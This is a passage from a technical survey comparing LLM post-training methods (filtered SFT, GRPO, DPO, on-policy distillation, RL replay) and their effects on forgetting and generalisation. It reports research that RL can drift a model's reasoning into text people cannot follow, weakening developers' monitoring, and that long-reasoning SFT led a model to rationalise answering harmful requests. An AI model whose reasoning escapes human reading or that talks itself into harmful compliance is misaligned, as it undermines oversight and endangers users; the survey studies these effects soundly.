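Filtering performs nearly as well as RL when the samples are freshly generated. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from a pool of about 860,000, sampling four answers for each of 1,024 problems per iteration. RAFT, the filtering method, averaged 52.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO, the RL method, averaged 56.3%. Adding importance weights and clipping to correct for several updates per batch raised RAFT's average to 56.1%. This version learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, but then its entropy fell to a low level and GRPO overtook it.

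The gap is larger with old samples. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems, such as filtering a range of integers and reporting the median of those left. For filtered SFT, the base model answered each prompt 192 times before training began, whereas GRPO sampled from the current model over 300 steps. The two methods had the same number of rollouts on the first two sets of prompts below, and GRPO had 37% more on the third.

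| Training prompts | Filtered SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 that the model solved sometimes but not always | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Filtered SFT hardly changed accuracy from the untrained model's 67.3%, even though Chaudhry tried nine settings for each prompt set and only one recipe for GRPO. Selecting the prompts that GRPO can learn from did not help filtered SFT either. Training on the 73 prompts in three rounds, each with samples from the latest model, raised accuracy on the held-out test problems to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. That estimate is uncertain because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

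The results may also understate how well the method can work, because the filter kept every correct answer. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers in the mixed set came from hard prompts, where GRPO made most of its gains. Keeping the same number of answers for each prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Filtered self-training therefore looks sufficient when a developer can resample often and has many prompts, though GRPO may still perform better over a long run. Filtered self-training is also useful after RL, when the model generating the outputs is already good. DeepSeek-R1's developers ran a round of it between two RL stages. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes the same arrangement. An RL-trained model generates four solutions per question, a language model rejects those with poor reasoning, and the developers train a fresh copy of the pretrained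 model on the remaining solutions before a second stage of RL.

### Preference pairs

Some tasks have no verifier, but a person or a model can say which of two answers is better. DPO trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it raises $\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ and

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right].$$

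Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the starting model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\big].$$

If B beats A in the running example, the bracket is (−1, +1, 0), which points in the same direction as the update from a GRPO group with one A and one B. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at one half and shrinks as training raises B's probability relative to A's, so pairs the model has already learned contribute less and less to the DPO update.

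DPO can train on preference pairs whether they are old or new. In offline training, every pair exists before training begins, while in online training the current model generates both answers in each pair. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies the range between them by varying how many updates pass before the generating model receives the latest weights.

The age of a pair matters because it provides information only about the two answers in it. Training on a comparison of B with A does not change C's logit. If C is also wrong and training on other prompts makes it more likely, old pairs of As and Bs will not reveal the problem, but fresh pairs would soon include C. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that repeated rounds of DPO often beat a single offline round. Similarly, in Asghari and colleagues' experiment with reward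 models, continuous updating did much better than collecting every comparison in advance.

When a verifier is available, training on preference pairs seems to be the weaker choice. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, repeated DPO averaged 48.8%, lower than RAFT or GRPO. Offline pairs are most attractive when the comparisons already exist and the model needs only a modest change in behaviour.

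### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation needs neither a verifier nor comparisons, but it does need a better model. The student writes a rollout, and the teacher reads it and computes the probability it would have given each token. The token's advantage is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}).$$

On average, these updates reduce the KL divergence from the student to the teacher at each position the student reaches.

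If the teacher answers the running example's question with A, B and C at probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a sampled A has an advantage of $\log(0.1/0.7)=-1.95$, and the push is (−0.58, +0.39, +0.19). A GRPO group of four As would produce no update, but here a single A is enough to raise B's probability. The student also learns which step was at fault. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that start this line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the earlier tokens.

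Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on 400,000 prompts with solutions from a larger model, reaching 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%, by extrapolation, and 9 to 30 times as much computation. Qwen's developers had earlier compared distillation with RL from the same starting point. RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. These compute figures exclude training the teacher.

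A stronger model is not always a better teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for success: the teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student has not already met in training. The student must also sample useful tokens before the teacher can reward them. One reason to do SFT on the teacher's outputs first is that it can make such tokens more likely.

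### Combining several teachers

In 2026, on-policy distillation became a common way to merge specialist models into one. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, introduced the version with several teachers. Developers make copies of one SFT model and train each by RL in a different domain. A student that starts from the same SFT model then writes answers to prompts from every domain, and the specialist for each prompt's domain scores the tokens. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way, and Lambert adds the latest GPT models. According to *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026), some developers also use the method to recover abilities that a model lost in a later stage of training.

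In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared it with other ways of combining skills in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column gives the share of the specialists' gains that each method kept, averaged over mathematics, instruction following and software engineering.

| Method | AIME 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Share of gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.5% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Specialists | 63.7% | 51.2% | 100% |
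| RL on all domains together | 63.8% | 48.8% | 88% |
| RL on one domain after another | 61.9% | 47.8% | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' rollouts | 63.4% | 45.8% | 82% |
| Merging the specialists' weights, best method | 64.0% | 48.8% | 86% |
| On-policy distillation | 65.3% | 50.4% | 94% |

Distillation used one rollout per prompt, since grading against a teacher does not require a group of rollouts. It matched the instruction-following and software specialists after 25,000 to 30,000 rollouts in each domain, while joint RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 to come close. Training the specialists had taken about as many rollouts as joint RL, so the full procedure does not use fewer rollouts. Its practical advantage is that separate teams can train the specialists in parallel, and a failed run affects only one domain.

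Ma and colleagues also replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model. The student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6%, below its starting score. The initial KL divergence between student and teacher was about five times as large as with the specialist, and the student mostly received penalties. Training collapsed when it used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position instead of only the sampled one, and the score fell to 0.4%. With the original specialist, that variant had worked about as well as the standard one.

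### Replaying a finished RL run

Distillation requires access to the teacher. Sheng and colleagues asked how much of an RL run can be recovered from its rollouts alone. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with MaxRL for 1,000 steps. Each step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems. They saved every batch and later tried to train a new copy of the starting model on the saved rollouts.

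Repeating the original RL updates briefly raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but accuracy had fallen close to zero by step 100. Truncated importance weights delayed the drop until about step 600.

They then ignored the rewards and trained a new model with plain SFT on all the rollouts, right and wrong, with one update per batch in the original order. The new model closely followed the original's learning curve. The table gives the average difference in pass@k from the RL-trained model, in percentage points, for $k$ from 1 to 32. The puzzle results come from a separate RL run on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the model must work out who is lying.

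| Benchmark | Untrained model, whole run | SFT replay, whole run | Untrained model, at the end | SFT replay, at the end | Last batch only, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 4.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.4 | not reported |
| Knights and Knaves | 49.0 | 0.6 | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The puzzles are the most convincing case, because RL had changed the model so much. The AIME result is weaker than it looks, since a model with no training would have been only 2.5 points away on average. Replaying GRPO runs and a MaxRL run of Qwen3-4B-Base also recovered their final performance.

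The order of the batches affected accuracy, even though the model saw the same rollouts in every case. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the mathematics archive backwards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, as the model trained on the latest rollouts, and then fell back to 57% as it reached the earliest ones. When the order was shuffled, accuracy levelled off below the original.

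Training 200 times on the last batch alone nearly reproduced the result of the whole run, and for MATH-500, about half of that batch was enough. This suggests that the early batches are unnecessary if only the final model matters.

Training alternately on the last archived batches of the mathematics and puzzle runs produced one model that scored 70.8% on MATH-500 and 68.3% on the puzzles, compared with 70.8% and 69.7% for the two specialists on their own tasks. On MATH-500, a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, improved about as much from training on the mathematics archive as from training on fresh outputs of the final model.

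### Why the wrong answers can stay in

SFT on every rollout moves the student towards the distribution that produced the rollouts, which is already better by the end of an RL run. Suppose RL has changed the original model's probabilities for answers A, B and C from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, with B still the only right answer. A student that starts at the old probabilities and trains on the new rollouts gets an average push equal to the difference, (−0.2, +0.2, 0). This training needs no rewards, because those in the original run already raised B's share of the rollouts from 20% to 40%.

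The student's expected update from the first batch is zero, because an identical model generated it. A slightly improved model generates the second batch, and the student lags that model by one training step.

The same reasoning explains why RL replay fails. Let $\pi$ be the model that wrote a batch, $\hat\pi$ the replayed model, $\pi^+$ the distribution of $\pi$'s successful outputs and $p$ its success rate. Sheng and colleagues show that, apart from a weight for each prompt, the replayed RL update increases

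$$p\,\big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\hat\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first term pulls the replayed model towards successful outputs. The second comes from the baseline and pushes the replayed model away from the model that generated the rollouts. This push is zero while the two models are identical, but it enlarges any small difference between them. If the saved rollouts come from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and rounding errors have moved the replayed model to (0.65, 0.23, 0.12), the baseline contributes −0.2 × (0.05, −0.03, −0.02). This lowers A's probability further when it is already too low. SFT on all the rollouts gives (+0.05, −0.03, −0.02), which corrects the error. In live RL, a pull towards the sampler can cause drift because the sampler moves along with the trainer, but saved rollouts stay fixed.

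Wrong solutions can also be useful training data when a stronger model writes them. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on only right mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B and another on only wrong ones. Both averaged 53.5% on mathematics, up from 41.0%. On general reasoning tests, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 66.2%, and the model trained on right ones scored 51.4%. Tian and colleagues credit the sound steps and greater variety in the wrong solutions. But they classified 2,599 of the 3,660 errors under "evaluation system" rather than logic or calculation, so many of the solutions may have been largely sound.

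### How much of the compute goes into the search

Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in RL goes into discovering a better distribution rather than learning from it. Thinking Machines Lab had argued the same from a different experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL, then used the trained model as the teacher for another copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The copy recovered the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL. The lab estimated that this took 50 to 100 times less computation.

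In the replay study, the saving in data is much larger than the saving in computation. The last batch holds 0.1% of the run's rollouts, but the student went through it 200 times, a fifth as many updates as the original run made. Updating on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so learning from the last batch took about 15% as much arithmetic as the whole RL run, ignoring changes in output length. On the puzzles, the student took 500 updates, or about 38% as much arithmetic as the RL run. In both cases the search used more arithmetic than the student's training, but far less than a thousand times as much. The search's share of running time is probably higher still, because generating text uses processors inefficiently. Lambert makes the related point that RL's share of GPU-hours overstates its share of arithmetic.

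In other settings, learning from the distribution was harder. SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model trained on school mathematics, was still 5.2 points from the RL result after training on the last batch, 3.0 after the last five and 0.9 after the last 50. Each of these batches held 32,768 rollouts, so the last 50 contained about 1.6 million. In a maze task, RL reached a success rate of 25.2%, while training on the last batch reached 15.7% and training on the last ten reached 24.7%. Training on the saved maze batches took about 8,000 updates, compared with 1,000 in the original run, so these results show no saving in computation.

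Search and learning are also harder to separate than the conclusion suggests. The last batch was good because 999 earlier updates had changed the model that generated it. The experiments show that a model can learn to copy a finished distribution with little training, but not that RL could have found that distribution with fewer updates.

The largest model in the replay study had 4 billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues tested training on the last batch with models of up to 1.7 billion. Their language tasks had short outputs and answers a program could check. The comparison by Ma and colleagues suggests that skill at longer tasks is harder to copy. SFT on the specialists' rollouts kept all of the gain in instruction following and about 81% in mathematics, but only 65% in software engineering, where a rollout can run to 50 turns. On-policy distillation kept 95% of the software engineering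 gain, probably because the student practised recovering from its own mistakes. The replay study also did not measure instruction following. Thinking Machines Lab found that SFT can damage this ability even when a model trains on its own samples.

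## What the model forgets or distorts under each kind of training

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others (catastrophic forgetting), and SFT usually causes more of this than RL. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Lighter training leads to both less learning and less forgetting, so they tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As RL raised a language model's accuracy on the new task, its scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only by lowering those scores, most sharply after training on mathematics. The RL objective had no KL penalty or other term to keep the model near its starting point.

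### Why on-policy updates tend to stay close

A task usually has many solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy updates tend to reach one close to the starting model, because they can only reinforce outputs the model already produces. SFT moves the model toward its training targets, even if they are far from the starting model.

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $p$ its success rate on a prompt, and $\pi_0^+$ the distribution of its correct outputs. For any policy $q$ that always answers correctly,

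$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0^+)+\log\frac1p.$$

The last term is the same for every perfect policy. The other is zero only when $q$ keeps the model's own mix of correct answers, so the nearest perfect policy is the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out. In the running example with B and C both right, the starting probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the distances are:

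| Perfect policy | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|
| B and C in their original ratio of 2 to 1 | 1.20 |
| B and C equally often | 1.26 |
| Always B | 1.61 |
| Always C | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the perfect policy nearest the starting model. The small steps earlier in this example don't quite reach that policy, because they drift towards B alone. SFT on demonstrations that all use C ends much further away than RL, but SFT on an even mixture ends closer. The result therefore shows a tendency for RL to stay close to the starting model, but SFT with well-chosen targets can stay closer.

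An experiment with a small image network confirmed this. The network first learned to recognise digits and clothing, then was trained to tell even digits from odd ones, with any digit of the right parity counted as correct. It forgot more about clothing after SFT on arbitrarily chosen correct labels than after RL, and least after SFT on the correct labels nearest to its own predictions. With a language model, SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL.

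RL differs from SFT in where its outputs come from and in that it learns from failures. To separate these two factors, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 sample from the current model, while SFT and SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO, use fixed data. Of the four, only GRPO and SimPO penalise wrong answers. GRPO and REINFORCE had similar trade-offs and forgot little, while SimPO behaved like SFT, so learning from failures does not explain the difference in forgetting.

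### How fresh the outputs need to be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion on other tasks. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For SFT, they used answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

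| Model and trained task | SFT, gain / loss | REINFORCE, gain / loss | GRPO, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
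| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE, without an advantage estimate, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. On-policy data is therefore the most likely reason for the low forgetting.

Training on the model's own outputs can limit forgetting even when those outputs are slightly out of date. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on the model's own correct answers, generating new ones at the start of each pass through the prompts. Two Qwen models trained this way matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. But when all the answers came from the starting model, forgetting was severe.

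This last result is odd because the starting model's correct answers are samples from the nearest perfect policy. But after instruction training with SFT on its own old answers, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a KL divergence of 52 from its starting point, compared with 2.6 after GRPO. SFT had at most five answers per prompt. Without fresh answers to correct the overshoot, SFT probably kept raising the probability of those exact texts well above their probability in the distribution they came from.

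Later work found similar differences between RL and SFT. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models trained by RL on one task after another forgot little, and that replacing RL with SFT caused catastrophic forgetting. In *GFT* (2026), SFT on mathematics lowered scores even on simpler arithmetic word problems, while GRPO largely preserved them.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

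Shenfeld and colleagues also propose a law that the further a model moves from its starting point on the new task's prompts, the more it forgets elsewhere. They measure this distance as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the starting model's outputs. Their theorem uses the opposite direction of KL. In the image experiment, a curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. For language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

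Other experiments support the law less well. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SFT on its own old answers to knowledge questions gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14 points, while GRPO on Countdown gave a divergence of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six runs per comparison. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that KL did not fully account for the difference between RL and SFT on science questions. RL also left more of the model's original circuits intact than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

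*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) tested a method that changes the weights at random and favours changes that raise the reward. Like GRPO, this method learns from scores on the model's own outputs, but it moved the model orders of magnitude further and caused forgetting. Learning from its own outputs is therefore not enough to keep a model from forgetting, and the form of the update also matters. Among the GRPO models, KL divergence had no visible relation to accuracy on earlier tasks.

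A large divergence is thus a reason to test a model's other abilities, but a small one is no guarantee that they survived.

Theoretical support is also mixed. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as one or two bell curves, with old knowledge at one place and the new task at another. With one curve, RL lost slightly more of the old knowledge than SFT (0.70 against 0.64 of the overlap). With two, one curve could move to the new task while the other stayed in place. RL then lost almost nothing and SFT lost 0.12, though RL also began to forget when the new task lay far from where the policy started. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that in a similar model, SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour entirely. Mixing old data into SFT prevents this in the model. But the paper's RL objective targets a mixture that includes the old behaviour,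 while its SFT data do not. The result therefore depends on the targets as well as the objectives, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out about a similar comparison.

### RL can forget its own training problems

A model trained with RL keeps unrelated skills fairly well but can lose solutions to the problems it trains on. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked the success rate on each test problem during training. They split the change in average accuracy into the rise from the start to each problem's best checkpoint and the later fall from that best. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on mathematics with a version of GRPO, the rise was 28.2 points and the fall 17.5, for a net gain of 10.7.

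The likely cause is that the training data change with the model. Problems the model always solves drop out of the updates, and training on the others can then make the model worse at the solved ones, sometimes until it no longer samples a correct answer to relearn from. Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of order by running SFT on saved successes from RL, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order produced more forgetting in all six settings.

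Adding a small supervised loss on past successes to the RL objective reduced the fall from 17.5 to 4.5 points. The rise also shrank, to 22.1 points, but final accuracy increased from 34.4% to 41.3%. On a puzzle that replaces digits with letters, ordinary RL stalled at 31.8%, while RL with this replay loss reached 58.6%. A KL penalty towards the starting model worked less reliably. It helped on coding problems, most of which the starting model could already solve within 64 attempts, but it can't preserve a solution that the model learned only during RL.

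### Whether RL generalises better

Whether new skills generalise to other tasks is a separate question from whether the model forgets old ones. In 2025, Chu and colleagues summarised an influential comparison on synthetic tasks as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", but newer evidence doesn't support that as a general rule.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model's mathematics scores had improved, but its scores on other tasks had risen only slightly or fallen, as earlier studies had found. With more passes, scores on several other tasks dipped, then rose above their starting level. The table shows results after eight passes, alongside results from training on other data.

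| SFT data | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, short human solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on reasoning about a simple number puzzle improved performance in coding and science, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking carried over. Training on the short human solutions, which varied in quality, harmed performance broadly. Model size also mattered, as the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse, and its answers stayed long.

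Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same model, problems and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results on general abilities were mixed. This shows that SFT can generalise well, but not that it is the better algorithm, because SFT had the benefit of a stronger model's solutions and the comparison did not equalise computation.

The same habits may also transfer to harmful requests, where they are unwanted. Training on the long-reasoning data made all three models tested more likely to answer such requests, much more so than training on the final solutions alone. The 14-billion-parameter model rationalized complying, for example by calling the request educational, in 67% of its responses after this long-reasoning training, compared with 31% after training on final solutions and 6% before training.

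How well SFT generalises also depends on how closely the teacher matches the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. The Qwen student even beat the RL models on a science benchmark outside its training domain. In the paper's theory, RL amplifies every valid strategy the model already has, while SFT reinforces only the demonstrated ones. But RL can still eliminate a less common strategy over a long run, as the running example shows.

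### Drift in the language of reasoning

RL can also change how a model writes its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, and some recent models produce passages that people cannot follow. This is a safety concern because developers read a model's reasoning to check what it is doing.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the distance from human language to the model,

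$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where each output consists of reasoning followed by an answer. They prove three results:

1. Drift can grow without limit during RL even if the expected reward never falls. The reward depends only on the answer, so the reasoning can become anything that still leads to the right one.
2. Drift has a finite limit during SFT if the loss never rises. The data contain reasoning as well as answers, and a model that gave almost no probability to that reasoning would have a very high loss.
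3. Any limit on drift also limits the reward that a model can reach.

The limit for SFT may be far too high to matter in practice. If the loss on a prompt starts at $L$ and an output has probability $d$ in the data for that prompt, the model's negative log-probability for that output can rise to at most $L/d$. For an output that appears once in a million examples, this limit is a million times $L$.

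The third result is also weaker evidence about readable reasoning than it seems. A perfect model assigns no probability to the wrong answers people sometimes give, so the divergence is infinite however clear the reasoning is. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 30% of the time. A model that reasons in the same words but errs 1% of the time has a divergence of 0.78 from the answers alone, and at an error rate of 0.01% the divergence is 2.15. Sullivan and Koller accept that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they count this as drift too, because the same reasoning now leads to a different conclusion.

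They also tested how readable the reasoning was. They trained base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on school mathematics, with five RL runs and five SFT runs each. They cut each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked three other small models, which did not see the question, to guess the answer the trained model would give. RL made the reasoning harder to follow than SFT did for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. The pattern was the same when they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

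Before training, Qwen answered about 61% of the problems correctly, though it often kept writing after giving the answer. Llama solved about 8% and Gemma 3%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to find new behaviour instead of drawing on what it can already do. The Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions, since models from separate RL runs were worse at following one another's reasoning than models from separate SFT runs.

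The experiments used only three models and one dataset, so something else about Qwen could explain the difference. The SFT models learned from clear worked solutions, so the comparison shows that the RL models' reasoning was less readable than theirs, but not how much RL changed the starting models' reasoning. The experiments did not test the claim that limiting drift lowers reward.

### How both results can hold

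RL's Razor is about a model's distance from its starting point, while the drift theorems are about its distance from human language. SFT on human solutions can move a model far from where it started and still keep its reasoning readable.

The first drift theorem covers any sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that no training run would produce, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues describe where actual on-policy updates tend to go. An update can favour nearby solutions even though the reward permits distant ones.

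Difficulty matters because the nearest perfect policy is at least $\log(1/p)$ away from the starting policy, where $p$ is the starting success rate. This bound is 0.5 at a success rate of 60%, 2.5 at 8% and 4.6 at 1%. On a hard task, even the nearest perfect policy is far away, and it consists of the rare outputs that happened to succeed. If some of those contain odd wording, RL reinforces the wording along with the answer, and nothing in the reward discourages it. This fits the difference between Qwen and the other two models, as well as the simulation in which RL caused forgetting when the new task was far away.

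### What changes in the weights

RL usually changes the weights much less than SFT. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that SFT and distillation made changes 10 to 100 times larger. They then split the change in each weight matrix into separate directions,

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where each term links one pattern in the layer's input, $v_i$, to one in its output, $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. They kept only the largest term, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original weights. Across RL-trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, this single direction per matrix recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance. Models trained by SFT or distillation needed many more directions.

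The 99% is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes what the model could do before RL. If RL raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, 99% of the final accuracy would be 79.2%, which is still 96% of the gain. The main direction also changed almost linearly during training, and Cai and colleagues extrapolated from early checkpoints to reach over 96% of the final performance up to 2.5 times faster.

However, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that a single direction of the update accounts for only a small part of the change and has little effect unless scaled up. Using it alone also damaged other abilities. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, instruction following fell from 53.4% to 46.7% and a safety score fell from 86.6% to 82.2%. Ye and colleagues infer that the smaller directions protect these abilities, but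 scaling one direction up so far could also have caused the damage.

RL also appears to leave many weights unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models in *The Path Not Taken* and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, versus 0.6% to 19% after SFT. Much of this comes from rounding, because a small enough change to a weight is lost when the weight is stored in BF16. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training in 32-bit numbers removed this sparsity in the updates without changing performance.

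The location of the visible changes is more informative, because SFT altered the directions in which the original weight matrices act most strongly, while RL mostly avoided them. Five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. Their overlap was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that RL models move in different directions from one another, while SFT models share their main directions. These findings are compatible because two runs can change the same weights by different amounts or with opposite signs.

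These comparisons mostly use finished models whose SFT and RL stages differed in data, length and learning rate, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Weight changes alone don't explain forgetting either, since they predicted it poorly in the image experiment.

### What decides the choice in practice

The choice of training method depends first on what the model could forget. Most studies that found severe forgetting began with instruction-tuned models, which already followed directions and refused harmful requests. Ren and colleagues began with base models, which had fewer such habits to lose. Long SFT on a strong teacher's reasoning is therefore a reasonable early step, while RL, or SFT on regularly refreshed outputs, is safer for adding a skill to a finished model.

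If a model never succeeds on its own and needs a teacher's outputs, a teacher whose style is close to the model's will probably do less damage. Lowering the SFT learning rate also reduces forgetting, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

Ordinary SFT can cause severe forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), it lowered general abilities by an average of 33 points. Several newer methods try to reduce forgetting while keeping the simplicity of SFT. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the same loss function but makes the training data more like the model's own outputs, while *InfoSFT* (2026) changes the weight of individual tokens. *GFT* adds comparisons within a group and preserved earlier skills about as well as GRPO.

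If people need to read the model's reasoning, accuracy and KL divergence are not enough to choose a checkpoint. A developer can also run Sullivan and Koller's test during training to check whether another model can still predict the answer from part of the reasoning. The test matters most on tasks the starting model rarely solves, where RL is often most useful and the risk of drift seems highest.

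## Finding out what the update reinforced besides the task

A verifier checks only the answer, but the update changes the probability of everything in the rollout, including its method, its wording and any tendencies that produced them. Researchers can test how much of a gain depends on the verifier by replacing its rewards with random ones.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several reward rules and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

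| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The same, using only problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

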